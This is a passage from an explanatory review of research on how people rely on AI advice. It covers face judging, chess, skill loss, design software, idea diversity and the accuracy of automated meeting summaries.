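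*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Lancaster University in which 295 people saw 80 faces and judged whether each was a photograph of a real person or made by AI. Each face came with a prediction, which participants believed came from either an AI or other people. On average, participants agreed with 30.3 of the 40 correct predictions and 17.3 of the 40 incorrect ones. Whether they thought the predictions came from an AI or from people made no significant difference.

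Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, relying on it more when it was right. But someone who ignored it would also agree with it more often when it was right, because she can recognise some of the faces herself. People without guidance were right 67% of the time. At that rate, she would agree with 26.8 of the correct predictions and 13.2 of the incorrect ones. The guidance therefore seems to have moved people towards the right answer on about 3.5 faces and towards the wrong one on about 4.1. People with guidance were right 66% of the time overall, so it made almost no difference to their accuracy.

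The advice may have been even less helpful than this suggests. People in the earlier study that supplied the faces had averaged about 72% correct on the ones chosen for the experiment. Against that figure, correct predictions helped on only 1.5 faces and incorrect ones did harm on 6.1. Either way, the participants kept using advice that was no more accurate than chance, probably because they learned the right answers only for a few practice faces.

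Among participants who received AI guidance, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from artificial ones. This pattern did not appear among participants who received human guidance. Pearson and colleagues suggest that AI advice may be uniquely able to bias people. The evidence is weak because the effect appeared on only one of two attitude scales and the comparison between AI and human guidance depends on separate analyses of the two groups.

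### When people trust too little, or about right

The players in the oil-drilling game, who saw the yield after every click, did much better than the face judges. Solans and colleagues' aid was less accurate than unaided players, yet players with the aid beat those without it on all three maps. The worst version of the aid would have scored 33 points per click on its own, while people using it scored 70. Players with an aid took 55 seconds per map, compared with 37 for those without one.

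People also reject good advice. Pearson and colleagues cite a face-matching experiment in which people helped by a simulated facial recognition system did worse than the system alone, because they overturned some of its correct answers and failed to correct some of its mistakes. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants, none of whom were in combat, identified a military target, saw advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' judgement was less distorted than the public's, and their trust in the algorithm better matched the quality of its advice. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the cadets' better results, but the cadets also volunteered for the survey and knew they might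 one day use such systems.

These participants answered before they saw the advice, so coincidental agreement cannot be mistaken for reliance, as it can in the Lancaster results. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, similarly counts a case as automation bias only when a pathologist abandons a correct initial judgement after seeing wrong advice.

*Trusting the Tool* lists deciding before seeing the advice among the measures that reduce over-reliance. This takes longer, because people make every decision twice, and they may dismiss good advice more easily once they have committed to an answer. Kahn and colleagues could not measure that effect, because nobody in their experiment saw the advice first. People may also dislike the procedure. When Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's answer, participants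 gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

In an experiment with chest X-rays, radiologists responded less to an AI's predictions than they should have, one of the researchers told MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy. Yet when the AI was uncertain, seeing its prediction made them less accurate. They treated the prediction as independent of their own opinion, although both came from the same image. Suppose a radiologist and the AI each start from even odds of pneumonia and raise them to 4 to 1. If their evidence were independent, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, or 94%. But if both are relying on the same shadow on the lung, the odds are still 4 to 1, or 80%.

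AI advice can also make people neglect information the AI lacks. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* describes an experiment in which radiologists judged X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Without the predictions, the history helped most in the cases where it had the most to add. With them, it helped least in those cases. The usual division of labour, in which the machine supplies precision and the person supplies context, may therefore fail in the cases where context matters most.

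### After the advice stops

These experiments all measured decisions made with an aid. Other researchers have tested how well people do once the advice stops, even when all of it was correct.

Poulidis, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested AI advice on about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. In some games, an AI showed players the best move at critical moments. In others, it marked critical moments without recommending a move, and in the rest players had no help. Players who were shown the best move played better at that moment, but then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. Players who were only alerted to the moment improved less on that move, but also played better afterwards. Players did better with either kind of help than with none.

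Poulidis and colleagues think that recommendations interrupt a player's train of thought and reduce effort. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), point to another possible cause. A chess program's best move is best only if the player continues as well as the program would. Suppose a brilliant sacrifice wins 95% of the time with perfect play afterwards and 30% of the time otherwise, and a club player has a 40% chance of finding the right continuation. She wins

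0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 56%

of the time, so a quieter move that gives her a 70% chance would be better advice. Narayanan and colleagues show that if an adviser can step in only once, it should recommend the move with the best expected result given how the person will actually play on. On this view, players struggled after a recommendation because it had put them in a position they didn't understand. They could have been paying full attention. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could compare players who received a move with players who found the same move themselves.

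Attention signals are among the few remedies tested for this problem. They gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of a recommended move, but weaker players benefited less, and everyone needed time and effort to use them. They also require a program that can identify critical moments. The later mistakes came within the same game, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone became a worse chess player.

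In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested people after taking the aid away. In their first experiment, people solved 12 problems with fractions, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar that already held the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems. Those who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others, and skipped nearly twice as many. But the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed weak solvers from the unaided group, while the AI helped weak solvers in the other group reach that threshold.

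A second experiment used a test beforehand to exclude weak solvers from both groups. The difference shrank, with the AI group solving 71% and the unaided group 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about as many as the unaided group. This does not show that hints are safe, because people chose for themselves how to use the AI. Those who chose not to use it solved 89%, which suggests that the more capable or determined participants avoided asking for answers.

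Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so some participants may have stopped trying when the help disappeared. The unaided group had also just practised on 11 problems that many AI users had handed over to the AI. Missing practice is different from losing ability, though people who asked for answers did score 11 percentage points lower than they had on the earlier test.

When people are learning something new, the concern is that they miss out on practice. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could consult GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, with the biggest gap on questions about finding errors, the skill they would need to check an AI's code. They were not significantly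 faster on the tasks on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI. But they all finished, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the AI.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
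| Began with a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The slowest group also learned least, so putting in more time didn't help by itself. The two people with the highest average had the AI write their code, as the first group did, and spent only about four and a half minutes longer. These groups are tiny and nobody assigned people to them, so the table is a source of ideas for an experiment rather than a guide to training programmers. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think this is why they learned more. Nobody in the study could have lost skill with Trio,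 since nobody knew it beforehand. The evidence that practising doctors lose skills they already had comes from hospital records.

### From advice to simulators

The classic monitoring experiments apply most directly to models that take in live equipment data. Like the people watching the engine gauges, a maintenance planner who relies on the pump model to warn her about a worn bearing may assume that no warning means no fault.

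A manager who runs a what-if analysis chooses the question herself, so she isn't waiting for an alarm that might fail to sound, but she may never think to run the scenario that matters. She is also usually concentrating on one task. Lyell and Coiera's results are more relevant to her, because a simulator's forecast is very hard to verify in advance. The X-ray results probably apply too. If the manager and the simulator both rely on last year's sales figures, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

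Planners rarely get feedback as fast as the oil drillers did. In that respect they are more like the people who judged faces, who kept using worthless guidance through 80 faces. But planners have more time to think and more to lose from a mistake.

None of these experiments tested the remedies on a simulator, but some would be easy to adapt. A firm could train planners on old decisions whose results it already knows, including some for which the simulator's prediction was wrong, as Bahner and colleagues did with faulty diagnoses. Before running the model, a planner could take a few minutes to record the result she expects and why. The program could also use an attention signal to warn her that nobody has checked the model at fourteen customers an hour, without telling her whether to hire a second pharmacist. These remedies would help the regional director only if the slide also showed the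 warning and the planner's first estimate.

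## Experiments on creativity with design software and AI

Experimenters can score a chess move or an X-ray reading against a right answer, but a new product idea has none, so they must decide what to measure before they can test whether a tool makes people less creative. Suppose ten employees of a pharmacy chain each spend an afternoon using software to think of ways to get patients to refill their prescriptions on time. Their manager could judge how good each person's ideas are, count the ideas, check how much the ten lists differ, or take the software away and see what each person comes up with next month. A tool can improve one of these measures and harm another. Someone who uses AI to list forty kinds of reminder app has many ideas but little variety. If all ten employees hand in the same excellent idea, each has done well, but the group has only one idea.

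### Design fixation

Designers often stay close to the first or easiest solution they think of, a habit called design fixation. Software might encourage it by making changes slow. If an engineer has drawn a conveyor motor's bracket in detail, with dozens of linked dimensions, and a colleague suggests bolting the motor to the floor instead, she may need two days to rebuild the model, while changing a pencil sketch would take a minute. Software can also leave options out. If her stress program can predict the stress in a steel bracket but cannot model a rubber mount, she may drop the rubber for that reason alone.

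*Impact of CAD tools on creative problem solving in engineering design* (Robertson and Radcliffe, 2009) reports on a team of six engineers designing an experimental rocket engine. One of the researchers worked in the team for 20 months, partly part time. Three of the six engineers used advanced three-dimensional design software (CAD). As their models became more detailed, the team resisted changes to them, even changes that would have solved several problems at once or made the project less risky. Under time pressure, engineers sometimes chose the shape that was easiest to draw over the one that best met the requirements. A detailed model on the screen also looked finished, which discouraged people from suggesting alternatives.

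The engineers who didn't use the advanced software came up with more ideas, and the best setting for new ideas was a small meeting with a lot of sketching, away from computers. But the researchers didn't assign the engineers to their tools, so those who used the advanced software may have had jobs that left less room for invention. The researchers also didn't try to measure creativity, partly because doing so would have disrupted the team.

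Robertson and Radcliffe surveyed 212 CAD users, many of them from online forums, to see whether other designers had the same experience. About 19% said that the limits of the software, or of their skill with it, affected their designs. But just over half said the software's power tempted them to go beyond the requirements and aim for perfection, which can waste money but isn't fixation.

The survey tested fixation with a story based on the rocket project. Respondents imagined that they had already built a detailed, highly interconnected model when a better concept came up. Only 5% chose the answer that meant keeping the old design, and only 13% said they would have built such a model so early. Among people who used CAD constantly, 7% (about nine people) kept the old design, compared with 1% (about one person) of the others. The paper calls fixation "not a widespread" problem when reporting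 these figures, but its conclusion lists fixation among the effects that are quite widespread. The figures fit the first description better. They may still be too low, because an imaginary model is easy to give up and fixated designers may not realise that they are fixated.

A better test would randomly assign designers to begin with a pencil or with CAD, give them equal time, and have judges compare the results without knowing which tool each designer used. Another would let some teams simulate from the first day and others only after they had settled on several concepts. Evidence of this kind is scarce. Taleyarkhan writes in *Investigating the impact of CAD simulations on student design thinking* that very little is known even about how students approach a design task when using such software.

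### Cheap trials of unusual designs

Simulation might also make designers bolder. If an odd-looking bracket has a 2% chance of saving a company $500,000, trying it is worth $10,000 on average. A sensible manager would refuse to build a $20,000 prototype but agree to a $200 simulation, and to simulations of dozens of similar long shots. This only holds if the simulator is accurate for unusual designs, which are the ones most likely to fall outside its range of validity. A simulator that wrongly predicts that every unusual design will fail makes people more conservative, however cheap each trial is.

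Some evidence supports the optimistic view. In the experiment with the hospital model, students who had helped build it and had time to experiment were much more likely to test options not on the researchers' list. Robertson and Radcliffe found that many designers avoid the drawbacks of early detail by first using CAD as a sketchpad. In their survey, the most common choice (45%) was to add structure to a model only later. Constant CAD users were also more likely to report that it kept them motivated, though people who love CAD probably look for jobs that involve a lot of it. None of this shows that the finished designs were more original, so it remains unclear whether simulation makes designers more or less creative overall.

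Most experiments on the variety of ideas use AI that generates text, and their results may not apply to simulators. A chatbot proposes ideas, whereas an ordinary simulator evaluates the ones people enter, so engineers who share a simulator don't all receive the same suggestion. They might still all discard the same design because the simulator can't model it, which would similarly narrow a company's options, but the chatbot experiments don't test for that.

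### Better ideas that are more alike

In a 2024 experiment, Doshi and Hauser had 293 people write short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Raters preferred the stories written with AI, but those stories resembled one another more. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between quality and diversity.

A year later, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch found the same pattern in brainstorming when they reanalysed five experiments by Lee and Chung, in which people solved everyday creative problems with ChatGPT, with web searches or on their own. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues reran the original analysis in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT"* and report that ChatGPT raised the creativity of individual answers by 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations. But the ChatGPT answers were significantly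 less varied in 37 of 45 comparisons, according to *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* by Knowledge at Wharton, which is part of the researchers' own business school. When the task was to invent a toy from a brick and a fan, only 6% of the ideas from ChatGPT users were unique, compared with all of those from people working alone. Nine people independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle", according to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*.

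Researchers usually measure variety by having a program turn each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compute how similar the lists are, from 0 for unrelated ideas to 1 for identical ones. Chatbots have a recognisable writing style, which could make their ideas score as more similar than they are. Terwiesch and colleagues checked this with 200 product ideas from MBA students and 200 from GPT-4. The average similarity was 0.22 among the students' ideas and 0.41 to 0.43 among GPT-4's. After an AI rewrote all 400 ideas, 80% to 90% of the difference remained, so most of it came from the ideas rather than the writing style.

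Reviews that pool many experiments have found that people produce less varied ideas when they work with AI, but estimates of the loss differ. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, found that people working with AI were more creative than people without it by 0.27 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 61% of people without it. The variety of ideas fell by 0.86 standard deviations, but this estimate rests on only six experiments from four studies. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, covered 19 studies and 61 comparisons. A conference version of their analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the loss at 0.33. The smaller estimate is probably more reliable because it draws on far more evidence.

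However, the average may understate the loss at work. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer found the strongest effect when people solved a defined problem, such as improving public transport. The effect was weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. A product team's problems are more like the transport problem.

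### Ten employees and four ideas

Return to the pharmacy chain, and suppose that without AI its ten employees each submit their best idea. All ten ideas are different, and each has a 10% chance of working. With AI, each person's best idea has a 20% chance of working, but four people propose the same reminder app, three the same loyalty scheme and two the same delivery service, while one proposes a phone call from the pharmacist. The team now has four distinct ideas instead of ten. If separate ideas succeed or fail independently, and a company tries k of them, the chance that at least one works is

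1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

where p is the chance that any one of them works.

| Ideas the company can afford to try | Ten distinct ideas, 10% each | Four distinct ideas, 20% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 34% | 59% |
| 8 | 57% | 59% |
| 10 | 65% | 59% |

Every employee has a better idea with AI, which benefits a company that can try only a few ideas. The team without AI comes out ahead only if the company can try at least nine. So a company should worry about variety when trials are cheap and it needs only one success, which is also when a good simulator would be most useful. It should also worry if all its ideas could fail for the same reason. For example, the reminder app and the loyalty scheme may both depend on patients agreeing to share their data, in which case the four ideas are not really independent. Variety also matters because competitors may have asked the same chatbot and be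 about to launch the same app.

The comparison by Terwiesch and colleagues shows that better quality can make up for lost variety. They asked young Americans how likely they would be to buy each product. The average likelihood was 40% for the students' ideas and 46% for GPT-4's, or 49% when the researchers had shown GPT-4 examples of successful ideas. GPT-4 proposed 35 of the 40 most popular products. Raters found its ideas slightly less novel, but the students and GPT-4 produced the same number of ideas that were above average in both novelty and appeal. Much of the students' extra variety was not worth having, because their ideas that were unlike anything from GPT-4 tended to appeal less to buyers.

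These results are encouraging for companies that want a popular product costing under $50. They are weaker evidence about breakthroughs, which shoppers may not recognise from a paragraph. Nobody in the study bought anything. The study also compared students working without GPT-4 to GPT-4 working alone, so it doesn't show what the students would have produced with its help.

### Working professionals

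Most of these experiments used students and online volunteers. Holzner and colleagues looked separately at people with a business background and found no clear gain in creativity from AI. The estimate was −0.02 standard deviations, but the range was −0.58 to 0.54, so the effect could be substantially helpful or harmful. Laypeople gained 0.65 standard deviations. Experts may gain less because they already have good ideas, or because they are slower to take up AI's suggestions. Some experts benefit from AI in their wider work. Terwiesch and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which management consultants with AI significantly outperformed those without it.

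The estimated loss of variety among business participants was 0.87 standard deviations, almost the same as for all participants. It was not statistically significant, but there were too few studies for a manager to conclude that experienced staff are unaffected.

### Creativity once the AI is gone

Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, tested what people could do after using AI. In their first experiment, 460 people thought of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a tyre or a pair of trousers, in two-minute rounds. For three objects, one group saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, another saw seven strategies for finding ideas, and the third had no help. Everyone then played the computer game Snake for a minute before thinking of uses for one more object without help.

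The AI's ideas were nearly half a point more original, on a five-point scale, than the ideas participants submitted, yet the group that saw them was no more original than the others while the help lasted. This looks like under-reliance, although people may just have wanted to use their own ideas. Once the help stopped, this group did not differ significantly from the unaided group. The group that had seen strategies produced about as many ideas as the unaided group, but its ideas were less original and more alike.

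A second experiment, with 640 people, used puzzles with one right answer. For example, solvers had to find a word that combines with "shelf", "log" and "worm" (the answer is "book"). People who saw GPT-4o's answers solved more puzzles while the answers were available, and did not do significantly worse afterwards. Those who got hints instead scored 10.6 percentage points lower than the unaided group once the hints stopped, with a margin of error of about eight points.

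These results contradict the common advice that AI should coach people rather than give them answers. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with fractions, people who mainly asked for hints later did about as well as people without AI, but they had chosen to ask for hints, whereas Kumar and colleagues assigned the help at random, which makes their comparison fairer. But their coaching was a fixed block of text that people had to read within a time limit, and it may have tired or distracted them. A patient human coach, or a chatbot that answers questions, might do better.

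Neither experiment shows deskilling. People used AI for a few minutes and took the test almost immediately afterwards, so the effect could have disappeared by the next day. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that ideas stay more alike after people stop using AI, but the evidence comes from only a few studies.

### Bringing variety back

Terwiesch and colleagues tried many ways of getting more varied ideas from AI. The table gives one minus the average similarity, so a higher score means more variety.

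| Source of the product ideas | Variety |
|---|---|
| Students, without AI | 0.773 |
| Four AI models, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, with a random customer to imagine | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the most varied single model | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o, with a random design constraint | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, told to draft ideas and then make them more different | 0.698 |
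| GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o, one idea in each separate chat | 0.452 |

The last row is the most worrying for offices. GPT-4o produced fairly varied ideas when asked for a hundred in one conversation, where it could avoid repeating itself, but it kept repeating certain ideas when it gave only one per conversation. Ten employees who each type the same question into a separate chat are in much the same situation. Their manager would probably get more varied ideas by asking for them all in a single chat and sharing out the list.

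Changing the prompt also increases the variety of ideas if the change is relevant to the problem. Asking GPT-4o to design for a nursing student who works night shifts, or to design a product that folds flat into an envelope, added much more variety than putting a Shakespeare sonnet in the prompt. Repeatedly telling the AI to make its ideas bolder reduced variety to 0.575, because many of the bolder products involved scents.

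The evidence on using several models is mixed. The pool of four scored only 0.007 more than GPT-4 Turbo alone, a difference that could easily be chance. Pooling may mainly protect a company from picking a repetitive model, such as o3-mini, one of those tested, which repeatedly proposed desk organisers. Dolan also describes a study by Wenger and Kenett in which 22 chatbots gave more similar answers to tests of verbal creativity than 102 people did. All the models in the table date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better or worse.

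A company can also ask the AI for more ideas, since they cost almost nothing, but someone then has to read them all and pick the good ones. When Terwiesch and colleagues increased the number of AI ideas from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest AI idea fell by only about an eighth. The average was still falling at 1,000, but some student ideas remained far from any AI idea.

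Meincke suggests that teams begin with their own ideas and bring in AI afterwards. This is plausible, because people who start with different ideas should ask the AI different questions. The problems the students identified, shown in the table, are indirect evidence for it. Each student had noticed a different thing that annoyed people, and GPT-4o kept much of that variety when it proposed new solutions. But the students never worked with the AI, and imaginary customers chosen at random gave slightly more variety without any student's help.

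*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), a study of people writing metaphors, recommends a similar division of labour, in which people supply the ideas and AI polishes the wording. The polishing made the explanations sound more alike but left the underlying ideas varied. Simulated personas produced less variety than real people, as they did in the study on products. Making the AI's output more random added some variety but made it less coherent.

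*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that few experiments have varied when people contribute. A company could run a small one. Half of its teams would write down their ideas before opening a chatbot, the other half would start with the chatbot, and someone who didn't know which teams had done which would count the distinct ideas. The teams that think first should also keep their original lists, in case they drop the unusual ideas after using the chatbot.

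## Tests of automated meeting records and their effect on memory and decisions

A team that keeps its original list of ideas can later see which ones it dropped. After most meetings, people have only their memories and any notes, which software now writes in many offices.

### How "we could try March" becomes a launch date

Suppose three people at a pharmacy chain meet online to plan a refill reminder service. Tom, the engineer, says, "We could try March, but only if the pharmacists have had their training." Lena, who runs the training, says "Not by then" while Tom is still speaking. Ruth, their manager, says, "OK. Let's come back to it," so they have not decided anything.

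The software first turns the sound into words. Because Lena and Tom overlap, it misses her first word and writes "by then". Researchers usually score this step by the word error rate. They add up the wrong words (S), missing words (D) and extra words (I), and divide by the number of words people said (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I)/N

One of the 22 words in this exchange is missing, so the error rate is 4.5%. That is very good for a meeting, but the missing word is "not", and without it Lena's objection is lost.

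Next, the software assigns the words to speakers. Lena's two remaining words come just before Ruth's turn, so the software adds them to that turn. The transcript now attributes "By then, OK. Let's come back to it" to Ruth.

A language model then selects the points that matter, keeping the date and the manager's apparent agreement but dropping the condition about training. Finally, it sorts these points under template headings. One heading is for decisions, so the summary lists "Launch in March" there and assigns Tom to prepare for it.

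A later step can also repair errors from an earlier one. The model might have taken "Let's come back to it" as a sign that the date was still open. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two international contests, notes that language models can make up for some transcription and speaker errors when they summarise. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025), which presents a correction system, reports that the summariser sometimes used context to complete a fragment. This can hide an error, because a reader would notice a stray "by then" more easily than a fluent sentence built around it.

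### Wrong words and wrong names

Most published error rates for meeting transcripts come from contests on real recordings. One contest, NOTSOFAR-1, used 315 meetings with crosstalk and poor microphones. *Your AI Meeting Summary Is Probably Missing Something* (Saunders, 2026) reports that the winning system had an error rate of about 22% with a single recording device in the room and about 11% with several microphones. The score also counts a correctly transcribed word as an error if the system attributes it to the wrong speaker, so the error rate for words alone is lower. Newer systems may do better than those in the 2024 contest, but a better microphone is still probably the cheapest improvement an office can make.

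Transcription software can also add words that nobody said. Saunders describes a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues in which models sometimes did this during long silences. Meetings have many such silences, for instance while people wait for a slide to load.

A single transcription error could affect which evidence a court allows. In June 2026, a federal judge in Michigan considered an AI transcript of a police interview in which the suspect seemed to ask for a lawyer. If he had asked, the court might have had to exclude his later answers. The judge rejected the line as a transcription mistake, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Generated Transcript Mistake Doesn't Impact Court Ruling* (2026).

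A month later, an Indiana appeals judge noticed that an official trial transcript attributed statements by the prosecution and the defendant to other speakers, including the trial court and the bailiff. Prevail, which sells a product meant to catch such errors, says in *The Attribution Error an Indiana Judge Flagged* that AI likely produced the transcript. The judge wrote "presumably" when identifying the real speaker in two of the three misattributions, so even a close reader could only guess who had spoken.

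### What summaries omit, add and make firmer

*Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (Zhong, Wang and Zhang, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of summaries. The researchers had OpenAI models summarise 114 meetings (34 city council meetings, 22 internal company meetings and 58 White House press briefings). They then used both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 to compare each summary with a reference list of the meeting's points and decisions. All three researchers work at Cisco, which sells the meeting software Webex, so the test is not independent, though its results are not flattering to the summaries.

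The table gives the results for the company meetings, where people had reviewed the reference lists. The last column is calculated from the coverage figures, assuming that a meeting has five important points and that the model is equally likely to miss each one, independently of the others.

| Model | Claims in the summary that the judges accepted | Reference points covered | Chance of covering all five important points |
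|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5 mini | 72% | 87% | 50% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70% | 96% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 (later run) | 75% | 92% | 66% |

By this calculation, a summary that covers 92% of a meeting, which sounds nearly complete, would omit something important one time in three. The last column may overstate this risk, because a good summariser probably misses important points less often than trivial ones.

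The judges checked claims against a reference list, never against the transcript, so they rejected a true detail if the list left it out. The first column therefore does not mean that a quarter or more of each summary is false. For the press briefings, the judges accepted only 42% of GPT-5.1's claims, but another AI judge that scored the same summaries as a whole for faithfulness gave them 99%. These figures do not show how much the models invented.

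Outside the press briefings, each judge found an average of about three missing points per summary, two facts it marked as fabricated and four other claims that the reference did not support. Across all 114 meetings, the judges reported 131 cases in 678 readings where a summary changed how certain a statement was, as in the March example. That is about one case for every five readings, or ten a year for a team that meets weekly.

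This rate could be too low, because GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 had also written the first drafts of the reference lists. If they turned "we could try March" into a decision there, a summary with the same mistake would have matched the list, and they might not have marked it as an error. Lost hedges made up little more than 1% of the errors in the summaries' claims, but one of them can do more harm than a dozen missing details if somebody books advertising because of it.

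Older research also found that omission was the main failure. In a 2024 study by Kirstein and colleagues, which Saunders describes, people checked summaries of 35 meetings and found that 97% of one model's summaries left out information. Newer models omit less, but longer summaries have more room for error. GPT-5.1 left out about one reference point per meeting, compared with five for GPT-4.1 mini, but the judges rejected 18 claims per summary from GPT-5.1 and 12 from GPT-4.1 mini.

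### Whose words go missing

The correction system's developers identified two situations in which a person's contribution is at risk. In the first, someone makes a short remark next to somebody else's long one, and the software may treat the two as a single turn, as it did with Lena's. In the second, several people discuss the same topic, and the summariser tends to write something generic that loses the differences between their views. If Lena wants to delay the launch for training and a colleague wants to delay it for legal reasons, the summary may report only that the team discussed timing.

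People who speak briefly, or who disagree on a detail, probably have more of their points left out of the summary than people who make speeches. *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker* (Evron and Schneier, 2025) cites research in which models gave too much weight to the start and end of a transcript and too little to the middle, so when someone speaks may matter too. People whose accents the software handles badly could also have points left out. To measure any of this, researchers would have to count the points each person made and the share that appeared in the summary, then compare junior staff with managers, or native speakers with others.

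*AI notetakers are creating HR nightmares* (Stoller, 2026) reports that a 2026 study by Read AI, which sells a meeting assistant, found that junior staff in recorded meetings spoke nearly as much as managers and that women participated 9% more than men. These are the company's own figures, and they describe who spoke rather than whose remarks the summary kept.

Summaries can also add assumptions about a speaker's gender or race, which *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) includes in its classification of errors in conversation summaries. Another category is wrong linking, in which the summary wrongly connects two things that were in the conversation. For instance, if the team discussed holding the training in March and the launch in May, the summary might swap the months.

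### What people remember afterwards

Notes give people something to look up later, and writing them makes people choose what matters while they listen. When software writes the notes, people still have the record but do less of that choosing.

Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement*, tested this with 30 students at the University of Michigan. Each student watched three lectures of about nine minutes, with a different kind of help each time. The AI supplied finished notes every minute or two for one lecture, a summary of each stretch of speech as it ended for another, and only a transcript for the third. Students could drag any of this into their own notes. After each lecture, they answered five questions without looking at the notes.

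Students scored highest with the short summaries and lowest with the finished notes, a statistically significant difference. Scores with the transcript fell in between, so learning did not simply increase with the amount of work. Students still liked the finished notes best, because the notes were good and took little effort.

All three conditions used AI, so the experiment can't show whether people remember less with finished notes than with pen and paper. Chen and colleagues also chose students who found note-taking hard. Unlike in lectures, people have to speak in meetings, which may keep them attentive whoever takes the notes.

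If the result does carry over to meetings, automated notes weaken the main safeguard against errors in the notes, which is that attendees can object. A wrong summary may also change what attendees remember. Psychologists have known for decades that people who read a false detail about an event they witnessed often report it later as something they saw. A week after the meeting, Tom might read "Launch in March" and remember agreeing to it.

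An experiment could test this. Teams would discuss a launch, then half would receive an accurate summary and half would receive one without the hedges. A week later, the researchers would ask everyone what the team had decided and how much money they would now commit to a March launch. Comparing the two groups' answers to each question would separate the effect on memory from the effect on spending, because someone may remember the doubt and still follow the official record.

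### Time saved, and meetings half attended

The largest workplace trial that Saunders describes tested Microsoft's Copilot, which drafts emails and documents and writes meeting recaps. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues randomly gave licences to some of 7,137 office workers at 66 companies and measured the effects from the software's logs. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft.

Regular users spent about 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, but time in meetings did not change significantly. In six of the 66 companies, it rose by about 13%. The researchers suggest that people hold more meetings when meetings are easier to sit through. That is possible, but with 66 companies, a few would show a rise by chance.

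People with Copilot were also more likely to join a meeting more than five minutes late or leave more than ten minutes early. This may be a benefit, because someone who needs only ten minutes of an hour-long meeting can attend those and read a recap of the rest. The logs can't show whether she missed anything. But if the recap of the part she skipped is wrong, one fewer person could notice the error.

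Self-reported savings tend to be much larger than measured ones. Participants in a British government trial of the same product said it saved them 26 minutes a day. Saunders puts the measured saving in the Copilot trial at about 12 minutes a week, averaged over everyone offered a licence. That average is hard to reconcile with the 3.6 hours for regular users unless very few people used the tool regularly, so an employer should not base a budget on either figure.

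Tai-Seale and colleagues studied 52 doctors who received AI drafts of their replies to patients' messages. The replies became about 18% longer and reading time rose by nearly 22%, while the time spent replying did not change significantly. The study did not cover meetings or consultation notes, but a meeting assistant could similarly give everyone more to read, even if it saves someone the writing.

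None of these trials measured whether the recaps were accurate. A company could add this check with little effort by choosing a few dozen meetings at random, having someone listen to the recordings, and counting the decisions missing from the recaps and any listed that were never made.

Time is also the wrong measure for some users. An absent colleague may have no other account of the meeting, so even a summary with gaps leaves her better informed. A live transcript that gets one word in ten wrong may still let a colleague with hearing loss follow a discussion she would otherwise miss. She is also the least able to hear that Lena said "not", so she has the most to gain from more accurate software.

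### Records as evidence

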